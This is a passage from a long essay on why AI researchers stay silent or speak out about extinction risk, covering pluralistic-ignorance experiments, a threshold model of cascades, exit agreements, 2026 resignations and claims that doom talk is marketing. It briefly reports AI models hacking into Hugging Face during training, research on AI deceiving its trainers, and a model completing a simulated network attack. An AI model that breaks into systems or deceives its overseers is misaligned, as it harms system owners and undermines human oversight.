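These kinds of silence need different remedies. If people keep quiet only because they misjudge what others think, an opinion poll could be enough to get them talking. It would do nothing for someone who had signed a contract to keep quiet, and little for someone whose boss would punish her for speaking.

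### Students who didn't want to mention the climate

Geiger and Swim tested whether pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet about climate change. Most students in their pilot studies at Pennsylvania State University were on the concerned side, but only 30% of the 89 they asked realised that most students were.

In the first of the two main studies, 305 students who did not doubt climate change imagined working on a group project in the library when the conversation turned to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who correctly thought most students were concerned averaged −0.23, and those who wrongly thought most were doubtful averaged −0.85. Both groups leaned towards keeping quiet, and beliefs about other students explained only about 3% of the variation in the answers.

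The second study is better evidence of cause and effect. Groups of students voted with electronic clickers on how concerned they were about climate change, then saw a graph presented as the class's answers. Geiger and Swim had made two graphs in advance, one showing a concerned class and the other an unconcerned one, and chose between them at random. The students then learned that they were about to discuss climate change. They were more willing to take part if the class seemed to agree with them, and this was equally true of doubters and worried students. There were 194 students, but everyone in a session saw the same graph, so the number of independent trials was much smaller.

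In both studies, students who expected disagreement were reluctant to discuss climate change because they thought they would seem less competent. Expecting people to dislike them made no clear difference. Geiger and Swim also asked whether the students expected to come across as alarmists, and found no link between that expectation and what the students thought others believed. This is slight evidence that undergraduates, at least, keep quiet for fear of seeming ignorant rather than alarmist. AI researchers know far more about training neural networks than these students did about the climate, but extinction is a different subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had come across few of the core ideas of AI safety, so some of them may also keep quiet for fear of seeming ignorant.

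Telling people what others really think may do little to make them speak up. Sandra Geiger (not the Geiger who worked with Swim), Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries for *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*. People underestimated how many of their compatriots held views in line with climate science, by 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then gave some of them the real figures. Their willingness to speak up rose so slightly that the true effect could have been zero.

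One likely reason is that Geiger and colleagues gave people real figures, while the American students saw an invented graph. Another is that the real figures described a whole country. In the library study, what students thought about other students affected whether they would speak, but what they thought about the American public did not. An AI researcher deciding whether to mention extinction at a lab meeting probably cares more about what the others in the room think than about any survey of the field.

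### Grace's doubts about fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in 2017. He argued that because there is usually no fire when a fire alarm sounds, the alarm works mainly by letting everyone know they can leave without embarrassment. He thought nothing would ever do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, and that people who waited until it was respectable to panic would still be waiting when it was too late.

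Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, the project behind the best-known surveys of AI researchers, agreed with about half of this (Grace 2021). She tentatively accepted what she called the "fear shame" hypothesis, that people are generally less cautious because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. But she doubted that even real fire alarms overcome this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed where they were although an alarm was ringing. She thought alarms get people out of buildings for a mixture of other reasons: they wake people up, the noise is unbearable, and in a university dormitory somebody in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays.

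She also couldn't trace concern about most recognized dangers to a single alarm. Worry about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists who disliked particular experiments, and spread until it led to a conference at Asilomar. Other scientists objected throughout. She concluded from examples like this that concern normally grows in steps, through more evidence, more discussion and "brave people calling the problem early and eating the potential embarrassment".

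Grace thought people could make those steps easier. Evidence that doesn't depend on a person's own fear helps, because a researcher can then ask a colleague "have you seen GPT-3 though?" instead of admitting that AI scares her. Rules written long before an emergency also help, because people can draft them without looking frightened.

So far, events have fitted her account better than Yudkowsky's. ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the hacking incidents of July 2026 each made it more respectable to worry, but none of them settled the argument. President Trump still called the fears a hoax in September 2026. But her historical examples include only dangers that somebody eventually raised, so they would miss any danger that shame kept people from ever raising. She also admitted that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

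### How one person can decide whether a hundred speak

Concern can also spread suddenly. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will.

In a hypothetical group of 100 worried researchers, each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each number. The first speaks unprompted, the second follows her, and so on until everyone has spoken. If the second researcher's threshold were two instead of one, the first would still speak, but nobody would be willing to speak second, and the other 99 would stay silent.

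In general, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. When n people have spoken, F(n) people are willing to have spoken, so speech spreads as long as

F(n) > n

and stops when the two are equal. In the original group F(n) is always n + 1 until everyone has spoken. In the altered group F(1) = 1, so it stops after one.

The average threshold is 49.50 in the group where everyone speaks and 49.51 in the group where almost nobody does. A confidential survey would show almost no difference between them, so the second group's silence is not evidence that its members are less worried.

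One more speaker can also be enough to end the group's silence. Suppose a second person speaks regardless of how many others have, perhaps because she has resigned and has less to lose. The researchers with a threshold of two then speak as well, and everyone else follows.

In this model, all 100 researchers could know that all 100 are worried and still not want to go first. Pluralistic ignorance would make things worse by raising thresholds, since a person who believes she is the only worried one will want more people to speak before she does.

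People respond to who is speaking out as well as how many. A warning from Geoffrey Hinton counts for more than one from a graduate student, and new evidence can lower everyone's threshold at once. Once speaking out becomes popular, people may also join in without being very worried. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, brings in Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. A sceptic in a company full of worried people might then be the one who keeps her real opinion to herself.

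### What AI researchers think, and what they think their colleagues think

Many AI researchers are privately worried. In 2024, Grace and her co-authors surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and that 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so they generally had no AI company's secrets to keep or AI shares to protect.

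In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The 2023 survey had a median of 5%, but a difference in wording could produce the same gap again, so it would be rash to conclude that worry doubled in a year.

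These answers alone can't show pluralistic ignorance, which also depends on what researchers believe about one another. Suppose the same 1,580 people had also guessed their colleagues' typical answer. If most had guessed 1%, that would clearly show pluralistic ignorance. If most had guessed 10%, they would know how worried the field is, and any silence would need another explanation.

The evidence on this second half is thin. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky's staff met fewer strong sceptics among AI researchers than they had expected, which suggests that outsiders, at least, had misjudged the field. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement evidently thought researchers were misjudging one another too, since they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts were worried. They may have been right then, but the mistake is harder to make now that hundreds of well-known researchers have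 signed the statement and newspapers report the survey results. Still, a researcher who knows the survey results can be unsure what colleagues in her own department think.

At Anthropic, people seem to have known what their colleagues thought. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Jacob Coxon told WIRED that colleagues spoke of "crunch time for humanity", a phrase Gonzales (2026) used in the headline of *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Colleagues who talk like this are not in the position of the students in the smoke, and if anyone was unaware of their concern, it was the public.

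OpenAI may have been different. Coxon, who had also worked there, wrote that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He may have been right, but he may also have mistaken his colleagues' silence for a lack of worry, and the company's chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and wrote on Twitter that he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. His earlier restraint sounds like loyalty, or at least good manners, towards an employer of ten years. He didn't say that a contract had stopped him from speaking, and fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation, since he was 75 and had won the highest award in computer science.

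Hinton also hadn't been hiding his worry for long. Lichtenberg notes that Hinton told the *New York Times* he used to think general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. Most of his earlier silence therefore reflected what he believed. Loyalty can explain his silence only between when he changed his mind and when he left, probably a matter of months.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, refused to sign even though it could have cost him $2 million, according to Alexander.

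Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promise not to disparage the company. That July, Anthropic conceded that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

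This is the clearest example of silence by contract. It also means that the silence of OpenAI's former employees before May 2024 is weak evidence of what they thought. They weren't allowed to tell outsiders about the agreement, so an outsider could easily have taken their silence for contentment. But some who signed had no complaint, and others would have complained about their managers rather than the risk of extinction.

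The following month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible dangers. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these mostly protect people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

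- Not to enter into or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- To give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their contracts probably weren't the reason, because the letter contained no company secrets and OpenAI had just backed down over the exit agreements. The four probably feared for their jobs or their standing with their managers. California's 2025 AI safety law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to their managers or the authorities, though it wasn't written to protect people who post warnings on social media.

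### Coxon resigns and his colleagues agree

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a long post on X about how seriously the people building AI take the risk that it will kill everyone. Veiga reports that Coxon himself estimated a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade.

He had been at Anthropic for only four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

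Coxon's account of his colleagues is mostly about loyalty. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Someone who believes that has a reason not to embarrass Anthropic, since harming it would help a less responsible rival. He told Axios that this thinking sometimes turned into "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He also alluded to fatalism when he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Money may also have mattered, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and employees who had been there longer than Coxon had far more to lose.

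Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and warned that AI could kill all humans. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes more of his reply, in which he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marks agreed in his own thread, stressing that he was not speaking for the company. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

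The Next Web wrongly called Hubinger's statement "unprompted". He was replying to Coxon, which makes him look a lot like someone in Granovetter's model who was willing to speak second. No contract seems to have prevented him from speaking, since he did so and kept his job, and he defended his employer in the same post. His belief was no secret, since he had been publishing research for years on how AI might deceive the people who train it, and Dario Amodei had put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. His statement was new because it told the general public in words anyone could understand.

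The threshold model may also help explain why Coxon's post spread so much further than earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", got about a million. Coxon's got more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had changed. Opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people disliked the industry and were ready to believe the worst of it. The hacking incidents had also given his colleagues evidence beyond their own fears. Either change could have lowered people's thresholds. But luck can matter a lot in a cascade, and the view count isn't evidence that Coxon's estimate is better than Sharma's or Hinton's.

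None of these people has said that fear of looking foolish kept them quiet. Coxon came closest when he told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly". He may have been embarrassed by the word but not by the claim, since he was explaining that serious people in the industry expect the potential for human extinction.

That fear is more likely to matter for the academics in the 2024 survey, most of whom had no AI company to protect, but the evidence is still indirect. A professor who puts the risk at 10% on a questionnaire and never mentions it again may fear ridicule from her colleagues. She may also work in a field such as computer vision and never have been asked about the risk outside the survey.

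## The charge that talk of danger is marketing or lobbying

Fear of ridicule gives a professor a reason not to warn the public. Many critics of AI companies think chief executives have the opposite incentive, because talking about danger brings their companies money or favourable laws. If these critics are right, executives have a reason to sound more worried than they are.

### Three ways to profit from a warning

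The advertising argument is about sales. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasoned that anything powerful enough to end civilization must also seem able to answer a customer's office email. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Investors and customers pay more for AI that they believe is powerful.
2. A technology that could kill everyone must be very powerful.
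3. So a company that warns of extinction can charge more for its products and its shares.

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thought the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends them to.

The distraction argument is about present harms, such as discrimination, deepfakes and the water and power that data centres use:

1. Politicians and the public have limited attention.
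2. Talk of future extinction uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. So companies that cause those harms face fewer rules about them.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of danger "highly convenient" for the companies, whatever their leaders believe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasted AI executives with the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI executives invented the method of pointing to a much bigger future danger instead.

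The capture argument is about competitors:

1. Frightened officials pass stricter rules.
2. Strict rules burden small companies more than large ones.
3. So a large company can gain more from weaker competition than it loses by complying.

David Sacks made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, as Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported. He repeated it in August 2026 on a podcast with the investor Gavin Baker, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

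The three arguments lead to different predictions:

| Argument | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Most companies that sell AI warn of extinction, especially before launches and share sales, and investors respond well |
| Distraction | Concern about present harms falls as warnings increase |
| Capture | The companies that warn ask for rules that cost their rivals more than themselves |

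### Does danger sell?

Most of the biggest sellers of AI play down its danger, though we would expect them to stress it if alarm helped sell AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has profited enormously from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven in a *New Yorker* profile that year. Most of the listed AI developers that Saeri and colleagues examined didn't acknowledge misalignment.

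This is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry uses talk of doom as marketing, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia already had plenty of customers, whereas a young company that needs billions of dollars and talented staff may gain more from a dramatic story.

Critics also point to timing. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei's concern was genuine but observed that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". That is a fair point about his priorities, but the timing is weak evidence of a sales campaign because AI companies launch things so often. If a company has ten evenly spaced launches a year, 77% of days fall within two weeks of one. Amodei's most optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*,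 also came out a few weeks before Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, when someone using fear to attract investment would have had the most reason to emphasize danger.

The September warnings did not clearly appeal to investors. Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks fell in the days afterward, although share prices fall for many reasons. In November, Anthropic went public in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The warnings of extinction didn't prevent a successful sale, but they aren't needed to explain the demand for shares, because the company's revenue was growing fast.

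A reputation for safety can help an AI company attract customers and staff. A bank that lets an AI handle its customers' records wants a careful supplier, and researchers who worry about catastrophe may prefer an employer who worries too. Anthropic probably benefits from both. But a company can get most of this benefit by talking about its tests and safeguards, without saying that its product might kill everyone. The wish to look safe therefore gives a company as much reason to soften a warning as to give one.

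### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence of the effects that the distraction argument attributes to talk of extinction, including more hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that such talk had caused this. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. They also doubted that extra investment must reduce work on present harms, since it could fund that work too. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral, but its point about cause and effect is sound.

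Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril wrote that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

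This sequence has other explanations. The best-known attempt to loosen the Act that autumn came from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect European developers from foreign competition. The final Act still regulated AI in hiring and policing, and it added duties for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. If the companies hoped that talk of extinction would spare them regulation, it worked badly. Kayser-Bril also called it duplicitous for executives to demand a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignore it. That charge fits Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter and founded xAI the same month, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed.

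Warnings about AI don't seem to have distracted the public from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments. By the time Jacob Coxon resigned, after more than three years of prominent warnings, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, as Lichtenberg reports. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had both moved to pause or restrict them over the summer. People evidently kept noticing a present harm when it reached their own town. Lawmakers may be more easily distracted, since their time for hearings and bills is limited.

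*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who study AI's present harms came to distrust those who worry about human extinction. Some of the distrust was about money and attention. Some came from experience, because companies had punished people for raising problems such as bias, then later embraced the subject of extinction. Yet the two groups support many of the same policies, such as independent audits, which could check for both racial bias and dangerous abilities.

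A narrower version of the argument is harder to dismiss, which is that an executive who gets an awkward question about water use may well prefer to talk about superintelligence. Anyone could test this by checking which questions executives answer and which they avoid. But in the best-known exchange, in 2023, a senator read out Sam Altman's old sentence about the end of humanity, and Altman talked about jobs instead.

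### Whom would the rules hurt?

Some rules do favour large companies. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $65 billion in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites, so the law would cost it about 0.015% of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would lose 20%.

Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending. California's 2025 safety law, for example, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million. SB 1047 doesn't fit the regulatory capture argument well either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would have covered only very expensive models, and Anthropic gave it only cautious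 support after amendments.

Baker had also heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed it. The remark is weak evidence because it is second-hand and the company denies it.

Karpf has a better version of the argument. He noted that Amodei wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and OpenAI or xAI more, and exempting start-ups wouldn't change that. Karpf also thought Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, and a leading company might like a limit on the speed of development that keeps everyone in their current positions. But a limit that applied only to the most advanced models would let the others catch up. Whether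 Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic therefore depends on details that his essays mostly leave open. Anthropic's support for requiring tests it already does can't show bad faith, because a company that really thought those tests were necessary would also do them and want its rivals to do them.

In November 2025 Sacks also blamed people outside the companies, arguing that donors close to effective altruism had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). Two of these donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, so they could in principle profit from rules that favour it. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban the development of superintelligence. Anthropic is trying to build superintelligence, so a ban would be an unlikely way to protect an investment in the company.

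### Alexander's defence and what it leaves standing

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave three reasons for thinking all three arguments were "clearly false": experts outside the companies are just as worried, company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and plots like these would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's evidence about outside experts is strong, but it doesn't quite show that they are as worried as company staff. The 2024 survey found a lot of worry among academics, but comparing the two groups would require a similar survey of the staff. He also wrote that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. Still, to show that the companies did not invent the fear, Alexander needs only the weaker claim that many people with nothing to sell are seriously worried, and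 that is clearly true.

Alexander's history of Amodei is even more useful because it includes events that happened in private. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a policy adviser named Page Hedley. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that the AI labs form a coalition to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, and perhaps eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Amodei had no customers to impress in that meeting, so the story is good evidence that he was sincere, and also that some of his colleagues had other priorities.

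The claim that a plot would be dumb is the weakest of the three. Telling voters that a product might kill them is a risky way to get favourable laws, but companies do try risky strategies.

Serazio and Karpf, who both published before Alexander, are harder to answer than the cynics he had in mind, because their arguments don't depend on the warnings being fake. Serazio wrote that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says. A dentist who tells patients to look after their gums can be sincere and also make money from worried patients. Alexander's first two reasons show where the warnings came from, but they don't rule out that someone profits from repeating them now, or that profit influences which dangers a company emphasises.

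Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that people at the leading companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, their warnings could be alarmist even if they are sincere and not meant as marketing.

### When an action is better evidence than words

Talk is cheap, so critics reasonably look at what the speakers give up. Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe the message. Let c be the cost of the act and b what the speaker gains from being believed. Let v be the value the speaker places on reducing the danger, which is zero for someone who thinks there is no danger. A pretender will act only if b is greater than c, while a believer will act if b + v is greater than c. The act therefore distinguishes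 the two when

b < c < b + v.

For a public statement, c is often close to zero. The advertising and capture arguments imply that b is large. If so, even acts with a fairly high c prove little.

Coxon's resignation does well on this test. He gave up Anthropic shares that Alexander thinks were probably worth millions of dollars. He became famous, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) remarked that he would now have more career options. But he could hardly have counted on that when he resigned, since earlier resignation posts had reached far fewer people. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for "putting his money where his mouth is". His remaining shares in OpenAI complicate this slightly, because he would gain if warnings raised the value of every AI company.

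Companies have made sacrifices too. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention, so the lead Anthropic gave up may have been worth a great deal. Anthropic didn't describe its decision publicly until the following March, which means it can't have been much of a publicity stunt.

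OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is harder to interpret. The company stopped parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked into Hugging Face, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August, Kahn reports. The pause was expensive, but a second break-in could have brought lawsuits and angry customers, so an executive who dismissed the risk of extinction might also have paused training.

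### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller one. It warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing, but did not mention extinction. It called the decision an experiment and said it might turn out to be wrong.

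Newspapers shortened this to an AI that was too dangerous to release, and many researchers laughed. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Yann LeCun joked that human babies can also grow up to spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having them. Some critics made the more serious complaint that academics couldn't check OpenAI's claims about a model they couldn't use.

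OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI's statement about GPT-2 was mostly careful, and less alarmist than the newspapers' version, even though the episode looks silly in hindsight. OpenAI said that people might misuse the model, and later models did make spam and fake articles much cheaper to produce. Holding GPT-2 back for nine months also did little harm, so even a small risk could have justified it.

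This case gives the advertising argument some support. The announcement made OpenAI much better known, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. But four months later OpenAI released the full model for free. In 2020 it instead sold access to GPT-3 through a paid service, and said that preventing misuse was one of its reasons for not releasing the model itself. The safety precaution was now also a way to make money, though that doesn't mean it was insincere.

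### Claude Mythos and the software flaws

Anthropic made a bigger claim on 7 April 2026, when it said that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to several dozen organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

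Outsiders could check much of this, because they can test whether a program has a reported flaw. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on expert-level hacking exercises and reported that it succeeded 73% of the time. Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could have broken into a well-protected company.

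The security firm AISLE gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and several of them spotted the problems too. This suggested that Mythos was less of a leap than some headlines implied, though it didn't show that the small models were as good, because being told where to look makes the task much easier.

The response was more divided than in 2019. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of big banks to discuss the threat. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to a company that announces a bomb and then sells bomb shelters. Sacks said people had to take the cyber threat seriously but complained that Anthropic had a history of scare tactics. Others suspected that Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve a large model to everyone.

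Altman had a point, since the warning got enormous publicity and the organizations with access were potential customers. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million in credits and planned to charge for use after that. But even if the warning was an advertisement, it described the product fairly accurately.

The warning also affected policy. The Verge's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026) reported that Mythos had "genuinely spooked" national security officials, and gave this as one of three reasons the administration was considering government review of models before release. So fear does lead officials to consider stricter rules, which is a premise of the capture argument. Whether Anthropic benefited is much less clear, since in June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5.

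The two cases show that a company can make money from a model it calls dangerous, and that in April 2026 the danger was real enough for outsiders to confirm. But both cases concern misuse, and they can't settle whether talk of extinction is marketing.

### Did someone stage Coxon's resignation?

Sacks suggested that the resignation had been "orchestrated", which could mean that Coxon planned the publicity, that campaigners helped him, or that Anthropic arranged it. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

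Coxon planned some of the publicity. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, as Gizmodo noted. He probably expected his resignation to get attention. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that he had never spoken publicly about his fears before and that the post was his first ever.

Help from campaigners is plausible but unproven. In Interconnects, Lambert suspected that Coxon had told AI safety groups about the post in advance and asked them to spread it, a practice he called normal. He also noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar worries, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thought it all looked like a well-executed media campaign but concluded that it was opportunistic and that nobody had expected the post to spread so far. His opinion carries some weight because he disagrees with Coxon about extinction and thought the episode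 was "very bad for the AI ecosystem".

There is no public evidence that Anthropic arranged the resignation. The main grounds for suspicion are that its employees backed Coxon and that Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). But Coxon had written that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Few companies would choose to publicise either statement just before selling shares. Amodei also had an obvious reason to agree with Coxon, since he had been giving similar warnings for years and would have looked dishonest denying them.

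Some investors saw the resignation as a test of the company. SiliconANGLE quoted the investor Azeem Azhar, who said that if Anthropic was honest, the risk had better appear in its prospectus. The prospectus did include the risk, although lawyers might have put it there whatever Anthropic's leaders believed.

### The fear of seeming manipulative

Even when these suspicions are unfounded, they can affect what companies say. An executive who expects people to treat every warning as an advertisement may say less because he is afraid they will doubt his honesty, whereas a scientist who worries about seeming hysterical is afraid they will doubt her judgement.

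Evidence of danger helps a scientist's credibility more than an AI executive's. If a scientist can show that a model broke into another company's servers, she seems less alarmist. But an executive who shows the same thing about his own model also advertises how capable it is. He might therefore leave the finding out of the launch announcement, publish it months later in a technical document, or ask an outside tester to report it. Publishing it late would keep customers from learning about the danger when they most needed to know.

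It is hard to say how often companies tone down warnings that might look like marketing, because none appears to have admitted doing so. Amodei came closest with his 2024 remark about companies that sound like propagandists, but he gave that as a reason to talk less about AI's benefits, which left him free to talk about the risks. While some suspected Amodei of using fear to sell AI, the investor Baker complained in August 2026 that his warnings were turning the public against AI and making it harder to sell, and asked him to be more positive. Amodei replied that the public's distrust could not be cured by "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin".

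Employees can try to escape the suspicion that their warnings are marketing or lobbying by leaving, since someone without shares has less to gain. Coxon left and wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Sacks made his suggestion about orchestration eight days later.

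## Whether to speak bluntly or with restraint

Jacob Coxon said plainly what he feared, and some people asked who had put him up to it. Many others who share his fear have chosen milder words because they expect to achieve more that way. Most people on both sides think the danger is real, but they disagree about how listeners react to hearing about it and how much a speaker owes those listeners.

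### The case for restraint

People who recommend restraint usually rely on four claims:

1. A stark warning costs the speaker credibility with the people who could act on it.
2. Lost credibility is hard to regain.
3. Milder language can win the same precautions.
4. Stark warnings provoke a backlash that polarizes the issue.

Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to tone a warning down even if every word of the stark version is accurate.

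Some legislators think less of people who bring them stark warnings. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted the senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Experiments that mostly found little or no harm to the speaker could not have detected this, because they tested the general public. But the same legislator wanted Congress to get a better grip on AI and supported a special committee on it. Dozens of other members, mostly Democrats, responded to Coxon by calling for urgent action.

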